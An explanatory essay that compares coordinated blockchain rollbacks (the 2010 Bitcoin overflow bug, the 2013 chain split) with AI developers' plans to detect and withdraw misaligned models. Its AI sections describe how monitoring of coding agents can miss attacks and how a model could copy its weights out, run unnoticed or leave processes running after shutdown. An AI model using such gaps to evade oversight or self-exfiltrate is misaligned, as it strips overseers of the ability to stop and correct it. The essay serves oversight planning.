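# Social rollback as the last backstop when AI safeguards fail

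## What a social rollback is and how people coordinate one

A social rollback is a reset, reversal or mass departure that people coordinate after a shared system's built-in protections have failed or fallen into the wrong hands. Blockchains, the jointly kept ledgers behind Bitcoin and other digital currencies, provide the best-documented cases because their users have several times had to decide in public whether to undo a theft or a software error. In 2016, for example, most of the people running Ethereum, another large blockchain, installed new software that took back the money stolen from The DAO, an investment fund run by code. In artificial intelligence (AI), staff, companies or officials have also reversed decisions or pulled systems out of use. Many plans for AI safety depend on people being able to do this again under worse conditions, but few specify who would decide or how fast.

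### Safeguards and what is left when they fail

A safeguard is a technical or institutional mechanism meant to prevent harm without a new collective decision each time. Examples include a bank's daily withdrawal limit and Ethereum's rule for destroying part of an operator's deposit if the operator cheats.

Some safeguards fail because the attacker is bigger than the designers allowed for. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, gave the example of networks like Bitcoin, whose operators compete with computing power. Such a network is provably secure if attackers hold less than 25% of that power and everyone else is rational and does not collude. Past a certain size, the protection fails completely, because an attacker strong enough to succeed pays nothing for the attack. Other safeguards fail because of a software error. Capture is harder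 to spot, because the mechanism keeps working as written. Kiayias and Lazos (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of how blockchains make decisions, describe the attack on Beanstalk, an application whose token holders voted on proposals. The attacker borrowed enough tokens to hold a majority, passed a malicious proposal in a vote that ran correctly, and quickly put it into effect.

The last backstop is a decision by people, which can take several forms. A reset changes the rules or the operators, for instance by expelling the attacker, and continues from the present state. A rollback in the narrow sense returns the system to an earlier state and discards what happened since. Exit means leaving for a rival or a copy, alone or together, or threatening to leave. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted exit with voice, meaning votes, protests and complaints. Berg and Berg (2020), in *Exit, voice,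 and forking*, add an option that suits software communities, in which a group secedes and takes the existing institutions and their shared history with it. People may be using that option less. *Disruptive Secession Displaced* documents its decline on cryptocurrency networks as they mature and settle disputes by other means.

### Blockchains, forks and AI models

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies, usually with no central keeper. Operators gather transactions into blocks, and each block carries a cryptographic link to the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the links that follow. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), written for the US standards agency NIST, calls such ledgers "tamper evident and tamper resistant". That is a weaker claim than "unchangeable", and social rollbacks are possible because these ledgers can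 still be changed.

The operators who add blocks are miners or validators. Miners, such as Bitcoin's, use computing power to work on a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error, and the winner adds the next block and collects new coins. Validators instead pledge coins, and lose some of them if they misbehave. Ethereum switched from miners to validators in 2022. Exchanges are businesses where people trade coins for other coins or ordinary money. They don't add blocks, but they have considerable influence over which version of a ledger survives. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, by Ren Crypto Fish, Lee and Alden, places exchanges, payment processors and large merchants in a group that can define which chain is "bitcoin" by choosing which software to run and which chain gets the ticker symbol.

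Small disagreements about a blockchain's history happen all the time, and software settles them without anyone having to meet or vote. For example, two operators may publish rival blocks at nearly the same moment, one containing a payment that the other lacks. The same coin may then briefly look spent in one version and unspent in the other. Most networks wait for the next block and adopt whichever chain is then longer. If the block containing the payment loses, the payment goes back into the queue. Replacing recent blocks with a competing version is called a reorganisation.

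Konstantopoulos and Buterin (2021) define finality as the point at which the rules favour a block so strongly that replacing it is mathematically impossible or at least economically infeasible. In their comparison, Bitcoin never quite reaches that point, Ethereum's validator design reaches it in about 12 minutes, and Tendermint, a rival design, reaches it in one to ten seconds. Ethereum's software will not undo a final block, so anyone who wants to remove one has to persuade other people to override the software.

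A fork is a change to a blockchain's rules or history. In a soft fork the new rules are stricter than the old, so computers that have not updated still accept the new blocks. For example, if a network halves its maximum block size, the smaller blocks are still valid under the old rules. In a hard fork the old software rejects the new blocks. If some operators refuse the change, the chain splits into two ledgers that share a past and continue side by side, and everyone who held coins before the split holds them on both. Kiayias and Lazos point out that a split also divides the engineers and the computing power, which leaves each half easier to attack. Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues put the median time for a Bitcoin computer to update at about 40 weeks, so an emergency repair cannot wait for ordinary users and depends on the largest operators and exchanges moving first.

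Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. A copied model works just as well when nobody recognises it, unlike a coin on an abandoned blockchain, which is worthless because its value depended on other people accepting it.

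### The steps of a rollback

Ethereum's security guide, *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, describes the limits of automatic protection. An attacker with a third of the pledged coins can stop new blocks from becoming final, but the software then drains the deposits of validators who fail to vote with the rest, until the others hold two thirds of the pledged coins again. An attacker with two thirds of the coins can finalise any history they like. In that case the guide relies on people, whom it calls "the last line of defense".

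Before people can respond to a failure, someone has to notice it and convince others that it is one. This is hard when an attacker has captured the safeguard, because the software then shows the attacker's version as the correct one. Most participants also aren't watching. Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues sort Bitcoin's stakeholders by state of mind, from passionate advocates of a change to passionate opponents, and judge that most people are apathetic or unaware most of the time.

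The next step is to stop the damage with a freeze, an order or software change that halts particular funds, accounts or systems while people decide what to do. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes the broadest kind, a "network freezer" that suspends all business on a blockchain until people have repaired it. This gives people time to respond, but it also stops every honest user from doing business. Somebody must already have the power to trigger the freeze, and an attacker would want that power too.

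People must then agree on a remedy, which requires deciding who has a say. Kiayias and Lazos distinguish voting rights based on identity, coins held, computing power and past contributions, each of which gives a different electorate. Liu and colleagues also list "benevolent dictatorship", in which a few developers have the final say. Some applications guard against capture by imposing a waiting period between a vote and its execution, which would have weakened the Beanstalk attack. However, the delay also gives a thief more time to move stolen money.

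The remedy can be mild or harsh. On Ethereum, the community could only expel the attacker's validators, or it could also cancel their past rewards or destroy their whole deposit. It would also have to choose the block from which honest history resumes. Carrying out the decision takes new software, operators willing to install it, and exchanges willing to follow. Honest people also lose from a rollback. An exchange may have paid out dollars against a deposit that the rollback erases, and stolen coins may already have mixed with everyone else's.

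The step people most easily forget is making the rollback last. The people repairing the system have to fix the original flaw, or the theft will happen again. Expelled validators can buy their way back in, though Ethereum's queue for new validators slows them down. By the guide's estimate, doubling the amount of pledged coins would take about 200 days. People who opposed the rollback may also keep the old chain running.

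### Ten operators and two chains

People who disagree about a repair often end up on the same chain, and a small example shows why. Ten operators must each choose between a repaired chain and the original. Each gains 1 for every other operator on the same chain, because a ledger is worth more when more people accept it. Each also gains *b* for being on the chain they prefer. Six prefer the repair and four prefer the original. An outcome is stable if no operator would gain by switching alone.

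With *b* = 2 the payoffs are as follows, with the payoff from switching alone in brackets.

| Outcome | Operator who prefers the repair | Operator who prefers the original |
|---|---|---|
| All ten on the repaired chain | 9 + 2 = 11 (0) | 9 (2) |
| All ten on the original chain | 9 (2) | 9 + 2 = 11 (0) |
| Six on the repair, four on the original | 5 + 2 = 7 (4) | 3 + 2 = 5 (6) |

It is stable for everyone to be on the repaired chain. It is also stable for everyone to be on the original, even though a majority would prefer the repair. The split is unstable because each of the four dissenters gets 5 by staying on the original chain and 6 by switching. Once one has switched, the remaining three each get 4 by staying and 7 by switching. For the split to last, the 3 + *b* a dissenter gets by staying must exceed 6, so *b* must be above 3.

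When *b* = 2, operators' expectations of one another therefore decide the outcome and can override their preferences. An operator who prefers the original will still join the repair if they expect at least six of the other nine to join, and one who prefers the repair will give it up if they expect no more than three others to choose it. A public signal, such as an exchange's announcement or a release by well-known developers, can push everyone's expectations past one of these thresholds. Ten private messages with the same content would do less, because no operator would know what the others had read.

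When preferences are stronger, a split can persist even though every dissenter would be better off without it. If *b* is 4, each dissenter gets 7 in the split and would get 6 by crossing alone, but 9 if all four crossed together.

*The blockchain folk theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019) gives a richer model, in which mining is a coordination game with several stable outcomes, some of them with lasting splits. Their shorter paper, *Blockchains, coordination and forks*, has six miners, two of whom favour an upgrade. A block reward is worth 1 when five or six miners work on the chain, three quarters with four, a quarter with two, and nothing with one. The two can hold out on their own chain if the upgrade at least triples the value of their rewards, since three times a quarter matches the three quarters they could earn with the majority. Because the bonus multiplies the reward, and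 a lone miner's reward is zero, no bonus is large enough to make one miner leave a chain that all the others use. In the ten-operator example, the bonus is added instead, so a *b* above 9 would be enough.

Biais and colleagues also point out that miners on a minority chain accumulate coins that have value only if that chain survives. Their incentive to stay therefore grows with every block, even if the advantage that first drew them there fades, so a split becomes harder to resolve the longer it lasts.

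### Legitimacy

A signal works when people expect one another to follow it, which is close to what Buterin means by legitimacy. His March 2021 essay "The Most Important Scarce Resource Is Legitimacy", reprinted in *Proof of Stake*, defines it as "a pattern of higher-order acceptance". An outcome is legitimate in a group if the members broadly accept it and do their part to bring it about because each expects the others to do the same. Driving on the right is the standard example, since nobody gains by switching sides alone, even if they would prefer the left.

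Buterin lists six ways an outcome can become legitimate: brute force, continuity with what people accepted before, fairness, a process people already respect, good results, and participation in the choice. Continuity favors the original chain in any dispute, because whatever was legitimate yesterday is legitimate today by default. People who want a repair must quickly establish its legitimacy in one of the other five ways.

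The idea explains why formal control can give people less power than it appears to. Seven people hold the keys to the Ethereum Name Service, which assigns readable names to accounts, and any four of them could technically give themselves the best names. Buterin expects that users would then build a new registry that restores the rightful owners, and that applications would use it instead. He also argues that only legitimacy separates a rule change the community accepts from an attack by a majority of operators that the community later undoes.

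Buterin uses legitimacy as a descriptive concept, so an outcome can be legitimate and still horrible, and he includes brute force among the sources of legitimacy. A rollback that everyone follows may still be unjust to the people whose transactions it erased, so their losses need to be counted separately from whether the rollback held. The legitimacy cost of a reversal is the acceptance it loses, as seen in departures, lawsuits, uncompensated losers and later refusals to repeat it. In 2023, Buterin warned against relying on Ethereum's community for rescues of this kind.

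### The recoverable share, and what to ask of each case

Speed matters because damage moves out of reach. The recoverable share is the part of it still within the coordinators' power to undo when the system is stopped:

recoverable share = (amount taken − amount moved out of reach before the stop) ÷ amount taken

Suppose a thief takes 100 million dollars in coins and moves 10 million an hour out of the coordinators' reach. The recoverable share is 0.7 if the coins are frozen after three hours and zero after ten, however united the community is by then. Whether coins are out of reach depends on the tools available. Operators willing to change the ledger can still recover coins moved to another account on the same chain, but not coins already sold for cash. The recoverable share is also only an upper limit, because people may decide to return less than they could, or nothing. With stolen model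 weights, one copy in unknown hands can be the whole loss, and freezing the original later doesn't recover that copy.

We can then ask three questions about any case, on a blockchain or in AI. How long did people take to notice the problem, to stop the damage and to carry out the remedy, counting each separately? Who got their way, and did they win through the number of people on their side, coins, computing power, control of the exchanges or the threat to leave? And how much legitimacy was lost through the reversal? The last question can take years to answer, because a community's refusal to do another reversal only shows when someone asks for one.

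## Where AI safety plans rely on people to undo a failure

AI developers' safety plans consist mainly of steps to prevent harm, such as testing a model, limiting what it can reach and guarding its weights. If those steps miss a problem, the company has to notice it, stop the model and repair what it did. Part of Anthropic's published argument that its Claude models are safe enough to use relies on this kind of reset by people. But its safety policy contains no duty to withdraw a released model, no deadline for doing so and no drills to practice it.

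### What the published rules promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In this voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly leads its competitors, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will hold back until its own are at least as good. It does not promise a delay in a close race with careless competitors, although it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other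 cases too.

Before February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the 2025 version, Anthropic also promised that if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place at once, it would reduce the risk promptly in the meantime. Anthropic gave up the unconditional commitment because a developer that pauses alone may let those with the weakest protections set the pace. A blockchain operator who holds out alone against a repair faces a similar problem.

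*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider set of documents: an earlier 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, company risk reports, California's AI safety law SB 53, and the EU AI Act with its code of practice. From these it reconstructs how a typical developer controls the AI agents that write code inside the company, and records who is responsible for each control.

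| Question | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Typical developer, as Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company stop or withdraw a model? | No duty to withdraw a released model; a promise to delay development and deployment in two situations | It has "some capability" to pause, restrict or replace a model if confidence in it drops far enough |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Nobody named for a pause |
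| By what deadline? | None for withdrawal | None for a pause; SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Does it require rehearsal? | Not of a withdrawal | Mock attacks test the monitoring, but there is no shutdown drill |
| Does it cover copies or customers outside the company? | It covers weight theft and misuse by customers, but not the recovery of copies | No, because the analysis covers internal use only |

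Carlucci and colleagues note that the documents name an executive who may let staff use a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to cut that use back. Other powers narrow this gap. They also describe this executive as making general decisions about how widely to deploy models, and Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on deployment plans. Companies may also have appointed someone without publishing it. The public documents still don't specify who acts when a model already in use starts to go wrong, or what signal should prompt them to act.

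SB 53's deadlines are for reporting an incident to the state, so they do not fill that gap. A company could meet the 24-hour deadline while the model was still running.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can attack a specific step. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required something similar, called an "affirmative case", for sufficiently advanced models. Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

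Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a detailed argument of this type about Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic distinguishes between misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and unknown misalignment that pervades the model's behaviour. The argument combines claims about how likely or harmful each form is with claims about whether Anthropic would limit the damage.

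Detecting and undoing harm comes in at the last of these. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's summary posted on LessWrong, gives the reasoning for harm that begins inside the company and can be reversed. A model that sets out to cause harm will probably try many times. Many of those attempts will happen under monitoring, the monitors will probably catch at least one, and the company can then probably contain the damage.

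Monitors are more likely to catch a model that needs many attempts to do damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes 20 attempts, monitors watch half of them, and they catch one in five of those they watch. The chance of catching any single attempt is 10%, but the chance of catching at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one attempt is enough to do the damage, the chance of catching it is only 10%. Anthropic therefore argues separately about irreversible threats, which the summary describes as mainly a model copying its own weights to outside computers or running inside Anthropic's systems without anyone knowing.

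The 88% figure also holds only if the monitors' chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the monitors cannot recognise this type of attack at all, and a 50% chance that they catch 40% of the attempts they watch. The average chance of catching each attempt is still 10%, but the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to about 49%, and further attempts could never raise it above 50%.

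Anthropic is least confident that a reset would work when a model's misalignment is unknown and pervasive. It says only that it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm in that case, and relies more on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Both claims depend on models being unable to undermine oversight in secret, so both could be wrong at once. If models can undermine it, the absence of warning signs in earlier models is weaker evidence against misalignment, and the company's monitors are less likely to catch the harm.

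Anthropic's policy recommends evidence that models cannot carry out "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed) sabotage", which similarly implies that people can usually reverse sabotage once they notice it. This is plausible for a bad change to software, but not for weights that a model has copied to a stranger's computer, even if the company sees the copying happen.

Confidence in the argument had also slipped by August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute when it published its report.

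### What has to be true for a withdrawal to work

A company that plans to detect a problem and withdraw the model assumes that someone will notice in time, that someone will have the authority to act, that the shutdown will work, and that people can manage without the system. If each assumption has a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the plan has only a 66% chance of working.

An AI agent can do harm before anyone detects it. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both say their monitoring of internal coding agents reviews sessions after they end, and the published delay before a person looks at a flagged case is about 30 minutes. Some agents work for a day at a time, so a harmful action early in a session might not reach a human reviewer for more than 24 hours. For the most autonomous uses, companies add software that can block risky actions immediately,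 or run the agent in a restricted environment.

Human attention is also limited. Anthropic's reviewers could review about 30 summaries a week. OpenAI's monitoring covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and sent about 1,000 moderately serious alerts for further investigation in five months. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) states that the company had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

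Monitoring also fails when it doesn't cover all traffic. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web reported that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A calculation that assumed continuous coverage would have been wrong about those chats for the whole period.

People with the authority to stop an AI system may not use it in time, even when the danger is clear. Carlucci and colleagues list reasons a stop order might come too late or never: approval takes too long, everyone assumes someone else is handling the problem, or the person who should act would be worse off for doing so. They also include the after-effects of a false alarm. If a safety team shuts down a model that was working normally, colleagues may be slower to obey its next order. This is a loss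 of legitimacy in the sense used for blockchains, and the prospect of it gives the team a reason to wait for better evidence while the damage grows.

The technical ability to stop a model requires more than an off switch. An agent may have started other processes that keep running after it stops, or it may hold a password that still works after the company has changed the agent's permissions. Some shutdown methods need the program to cooperate, so a program that has stopped responding can delay them indefinitely. Automated systems may also have distributed the agent's harmful code before anyone orders a shutdown, and stopping the agent doesn't remove that code.

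Dependence is the premise that companies can most easily lose through success. A company that hands more work to agents has more to lose by turning them off. Suppose its agents maintain the software that engineers use to distribute repairs. Shutting down the agents could then also stop the repairs. Carlucci and colleagues count dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown among eight hazards of using AI inside a company, and set three requirements in response:

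- The company must not build technical or operational dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown at any point.
- If such a dependency appears anyway, the company must detect it and restore the ability to roll back and shut down before the AI does any more safety-relevant work.
- If the dependency has already led to losses, the company must stop or isolate the AI by other means, such as cutting its network connection or cancelling its credentials, and must redesign the system before using it again.

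The middle requirement is hard to meet because suspending the AI's safety-relevant work requires some of the control that the dependency has weakened. A company therefore needs to prepare alternative means of control before it loses the ordinary ones.

A rollback also needs a trustworthy earlier state to return to. Agents read a company's existing code before writing more, so over months their work, including any systematic errors, becomes part of the tests and examples that reviewers use to judge new code. Just as Ethereum's users would have to pick a block to resume from, a software company would have to decide which month's code it still trusts, and it would lose the good work done since then.

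These findings describe how a shutdown could fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic company from public documents, without access to operating records. They used a language model to help generate about 250 failure scenarios, which they checked and grouped into around 30 types. They accept that other analysts could produce a different list from the same documents.

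### How much a reset could still undo

The value of a reset depends on how far the harm has gone. For Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, placed 12 published scenarios on two scales. Severity measures how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They divide the results into three degrees of loss of control:

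- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

Social rollback is most useful in the bounded cases, because an operator can usually deal with a deviation without organising anyone else, and nobody would be left to reverse an extinction. Persistence and the recoverable share are related but different measures. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its records and then stops, the harm has no persistence because there is nothing left to interrupt, but the recoverable share is zero.

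Experts also disagree about whether people can regain control once they have lost it. A 2025 report on emergency preparedness by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition allows for recovery, as does the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both describe loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it, so under their definition an emergency plan has to succeed before people lose control.

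Carlucci and colleagues define a company as having lost control when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A company with a working off switch could therefore still lose control if its managers needed two days to agree to use it and the harm happened within one.

Stix and colleagues call for wide-reaching emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect. They argue that society would need such plans even if researchers solved alignment, because an aligned system can still malfunction. They also expect companies and governments to keep giving AI systems more access to important work, which would make the systems more disruptive to switch off and increase the damage they could do.

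### Protections that do not rely on a reset

Most of the protections in these plans are meant to work without anyone having to undo anything. If tests show that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company does not need to catch amateurs who try to use it for that. Anthropic's policy allows the argument that sabotage risk is low to rest at first largely on similar evidence that models lack the necessary abilities. This evidence goes out of date as models improve, and developers are expected under the policy to add monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

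Companies can also test their safeguards in advance. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded that the company had completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters against biological and chemical weapons. The target was to at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic met the target three months early, which is evidence that it has become better at finding holes before attackers do, at least in this area.

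Protecting the weights matters because theft is very hard to reverse. In public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found measures including limits on how fast data can leave employees' devices, hardware security keys, and a rule that several people must approve access to the most sensitive material. The companies say these measures are meant to stop criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not highly skilled insiders or hostile states. Anthropic's policy recommends much stronger security across the industry for the most dangerous capabilities.

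Limiting what a model may do is another way to prevent failures. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions it needs for its task, and checking what each tool would let the system do before connecting that tool. An agent that cannot send data outside the company cannot copy its weights to an outside computer. This limit also makes a later shutdown easier, because there are fewer places to search for what the agent left behind.

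Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had also paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

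Pausing a model before release is much easier than recalling it afterward, because no customers depend on it yet. But a pause does not remove the risk inside the company. The developer can still use the model to write code and do research, and Anthropic judged in its August report that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from internal use than from use by customers.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

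When a company runs a model on computers it controls, it can withdraw the model from all users by refusing their requests, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download give up this control. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline and without the developer's permission, and can make more copies.

The developer can still delete the official download, change the licence, release a safer version or ask other websites to remove their copies. None of this erases a file from a private computer or forces its owner to install the new version. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and any one of them is enough to spread the model again. The people who ignored the request probably include most of those who wanted the model for the purpose that prompted the recall.

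A public appeal can still reduce the harm. Large models need expensive hardware, so if cloud companies refuse to run a dangerous one, fewer people will be able to use it. But the companies would have to agree to this, even though they may compete with one another and answer to different governments, and their refusal would not stop anyone who owns enough computers to run the model.

A copied model still works after people abandon it, unlike a cryptocurrency, which they can make worthless by abandoning it. No later vote or order can reverse the publication of a model's weights, so developers have to test the model first. The tests also have to cover what the model could do after further training, since anyone with the weights can train it and may be able to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

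## Bitcoin, 2010 to 2017: two agreed repairs and one long dispute

Bitcoin's users dropped several hours of the blockchain's history in 2010 and again in 2013, each time within a day. Nobody could order thousands of independent computers to do this, just as nobody can recall published model weights. But both times nearly everyone wanted the same repair, and only a few people had to act to bring it about. From 2015 to 2017 the community fought over how large blocks should be, and some members left rather than accept the result.

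### August 2010: 184 billion extra coins

On 15 August 2010, someone exploited an arithmetic error in Bitcoin's software to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow for only 21 million. Bitcoin was nineteen months old, and a coin cost about six and a half cents.

Before accepting a transaction, the software checked that it paid out no more than it took in. LearnBitcoin's *The Inflation Bug Postmortem* explains that the software added up the payments in a 64-bit number format, in which a total that is too large wraps around and becomes negative. The attacker's transaction made two payments of 9,223,372,036,854,275,808 satoshis each (100 million satoshis make one bitcoin). Together they came to one million satoshis less than 2⁶⁴, where the format returns to zero, so the software recorded the total as minus one million satoshis, or −0.01 bitcoin. That was less than the 0.5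 bitcoin going in, so the transaction passed the check.

The faulty block carries the time 17:05 UTC. Jeff Garzik, a developer, reported it on the Bitcoin forum at 18:08. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, posted a draft repair at 20:59 and had a finished version ready for Windows users at 22:58. The patch rejected any transaction that paid out more than 21 million bitcoins, so miners who installed it ignored the faulty block and built on the block before it. Their chain overtook the faulty one at 08:20 the next morning. It took people one hour to notice the problem, about five more to release a patch, and another nine to get the repaired chain ahead.

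Writing the patch was easier than getting miners to run it. In *overflow bug SERIOUS*, a forum user called lfm asked for a fix as soon as possible. The replies were confused at first, and one user advised people to keep mining before correcting the post. Nakamoto asked miners to stop, because each block they added to the faulty chain increased the lead that the repaired chain had to overcome. Another user, kencausey, thought the community was "too big and distributed" for quick voluntary action, since many people had left their computers mining unattended. But two or three hours after the release, Nakamoto reported in lfm's thread that more than half of the computers connected to Nakamoto's own had installed the patch.

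People who weren't paying attention did not have to be persuaded, because the repair was a soft fork and computers with the old software still accepted the new blocks. Those computers switched to the repaired chain automatically once it was longer, at block 74,691, according to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*. Only miners had to upgrade, because the old software kept trying to put the bad transaction into new blocks.

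Honest users lost very little, because their payments went back into the queue and then into the repaired chain. Miners who had extended the faulty chain lost their rewards of 50 bitcoins a block. LearnBitcoin counts 53 discarded blocks and Farside's *A complete history of Bitcoins consensus forks* (2017) counts 51. By either count, the miners lost about $170 in total at that day's price. Nobody argued for keeping the 184 billion coins, since that would have made everyone else's worthless.

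### March 2013: the larger side gives way

No attacker caused the failure of 11 March 2013. Versions of Bitcoin's software before 0.8 used a database that could hold only 10,000 locks at once. A lock is a temporary hold on an entry while the program changes it. Nobody had thought of this limit as a rule about which blocks were valid, and version 0.8 used a database without it. A miner running 0.8 then produced a block that affected more than 5,000 earlier transactions and needed two locks for each. Computers running 0.8 accepted the block, but many running older versions ran out of locks and rejected it, so the chain split.

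Lead developer Gavin Andresen (2013) estimated in *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* that about 60% of the computing power was on the 0.8 side, whose chain was longer and growing faster. But the developers chose to abandon that chain. Version 0.8 could accept either chain and would switch automatically if the other became longer, whereas the older versions could never accept the large block, however many blocks followed it. Moving most of the miners back to version 0.7 would therefore put everyone on the same chain again. If the miners stayed on 0.8, every merchant and user with older software would be cut off until they upgraded.

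This was not obvious at the time, even to experts. In *Warning*, an email to other developers sent at 00:18 UTC, Pieter Wuille (2013) wrote that the immediate solution was to upgrade to 0.8. At 01:01 he told miners to do the opposite. Andresen had at first objected to abandoning the longer chain, citing Bitcoin's "first rule", that the majority of computing power wins.

In *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructed the night from the developers' chat log. People needed about an hour to realise that the chain had split. Sixteen minutes later, the developer Luke Dashjr explained the case for going back, and the group agreed 20 to 25 minutes after that.

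They could carry out the decision quickly because so much of the mining went through pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. BTC Guild had between 20% and 30% of the network's power. If 60% was on the 0.8 side, BTC Guild's departure would leave that side with 30% to 40%. BTC Guild's operator, Michael Marsee, told the developers he could restore the old chain's majority by himself, but wanted confirmation that he should. Wuille thought so, but wanted the others to agree first. Garzik and Andresen agreed within about a minute, and Marsee started switching. Marek Palatinus also moved his pool, Slush. Both men gave up significant money, since the blocks their pools had mined on the 0.8 chain would become worthless.

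Meanwhile, the exchange Mt. Gox and the payment company BitPay suspended deposits, which protected them from customers who might spend the same coins on both chains. A few developers held a key that let them send a warning to every Bitcoin computer, and they used it to tell people to stop mining on 0.8. A public notice, *11/12 March 2013 Chain Fork Information* (2013), told ordinary users that they didn't need to do anything because their software would find the right chain.

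LearnBitcoin's *BIP 50* puts the time from the large block to the chains' reunion at 7 hours 41 minutes, with 25 blocks abandoned. The next day, Buterin gave the more familiar figures of six hours and 24 blocks in Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) and estimated the lost mining rewards at $26,000.

The best-known loss to a business was a double spend of about $10,000 against OKPay, a payment processor. A customer's payment to OKPay went into the 0.8 chain, while another payment with the same coins went into the chain that survived. The customer was testing whether this was possible and published the details, and LearnBitcoin reports that OKPay got its money back. Christian Decker (2013), in *Some PR preparation*, found seven double spends in all. The largest was for 261 bitcoins, and the others were each for less than two. The repair probably helped the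 customer succeed. Andresen suspected that restarting the pools' software had erased their lists of waiting payments, so they had no record that the payment to OKPay had come first.

### Did centralised decisions save Bitcoin?

Narayanan argues that miners accepted a counterintuitive instruction because they trusted a small group of developers, who also had the alert key and direct contact with the pools. If mining had been spread among thousands of small miners, each might have waited for others to go first. The older software was also warning users that they might need to upgrade, which would have pushed more of them onto the wrong side of the split. He thinks a delay of a few hours could have left no single pool able to make the repair.

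Buterin thought Bitcoin would have survived if the developers had done nothing, though having to upgrade would have inconvenienced some people. Narayanan replies that the split would have lasted for days, giving thieves time to find a reliable way to double-spend. Some miners might also have stayed on the old chain on purpose. If the old chain had kept a tenth as much computing power as the other chain, each miner would have found ten times as many blocks on it, though the coins would have been worth much less. Nobody can test either prediction, but going back was the safer choice because it did so little harm.

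"Centralised" needs some qualification, because the repair required both the developers and Marsee. They could not order him to do anything, and he would not act without their agreement. Buterin worried that people who could coordinate a repair might also reverse a theft or block payments they disliked, since a small number of pools and large miners controlled over 70% of the computing power. He answered that miners could leave a pool they objected to. Miners can change pools almost instantly, and in 2011 many had left the pool Deepbit each time it passed half of the network's power.

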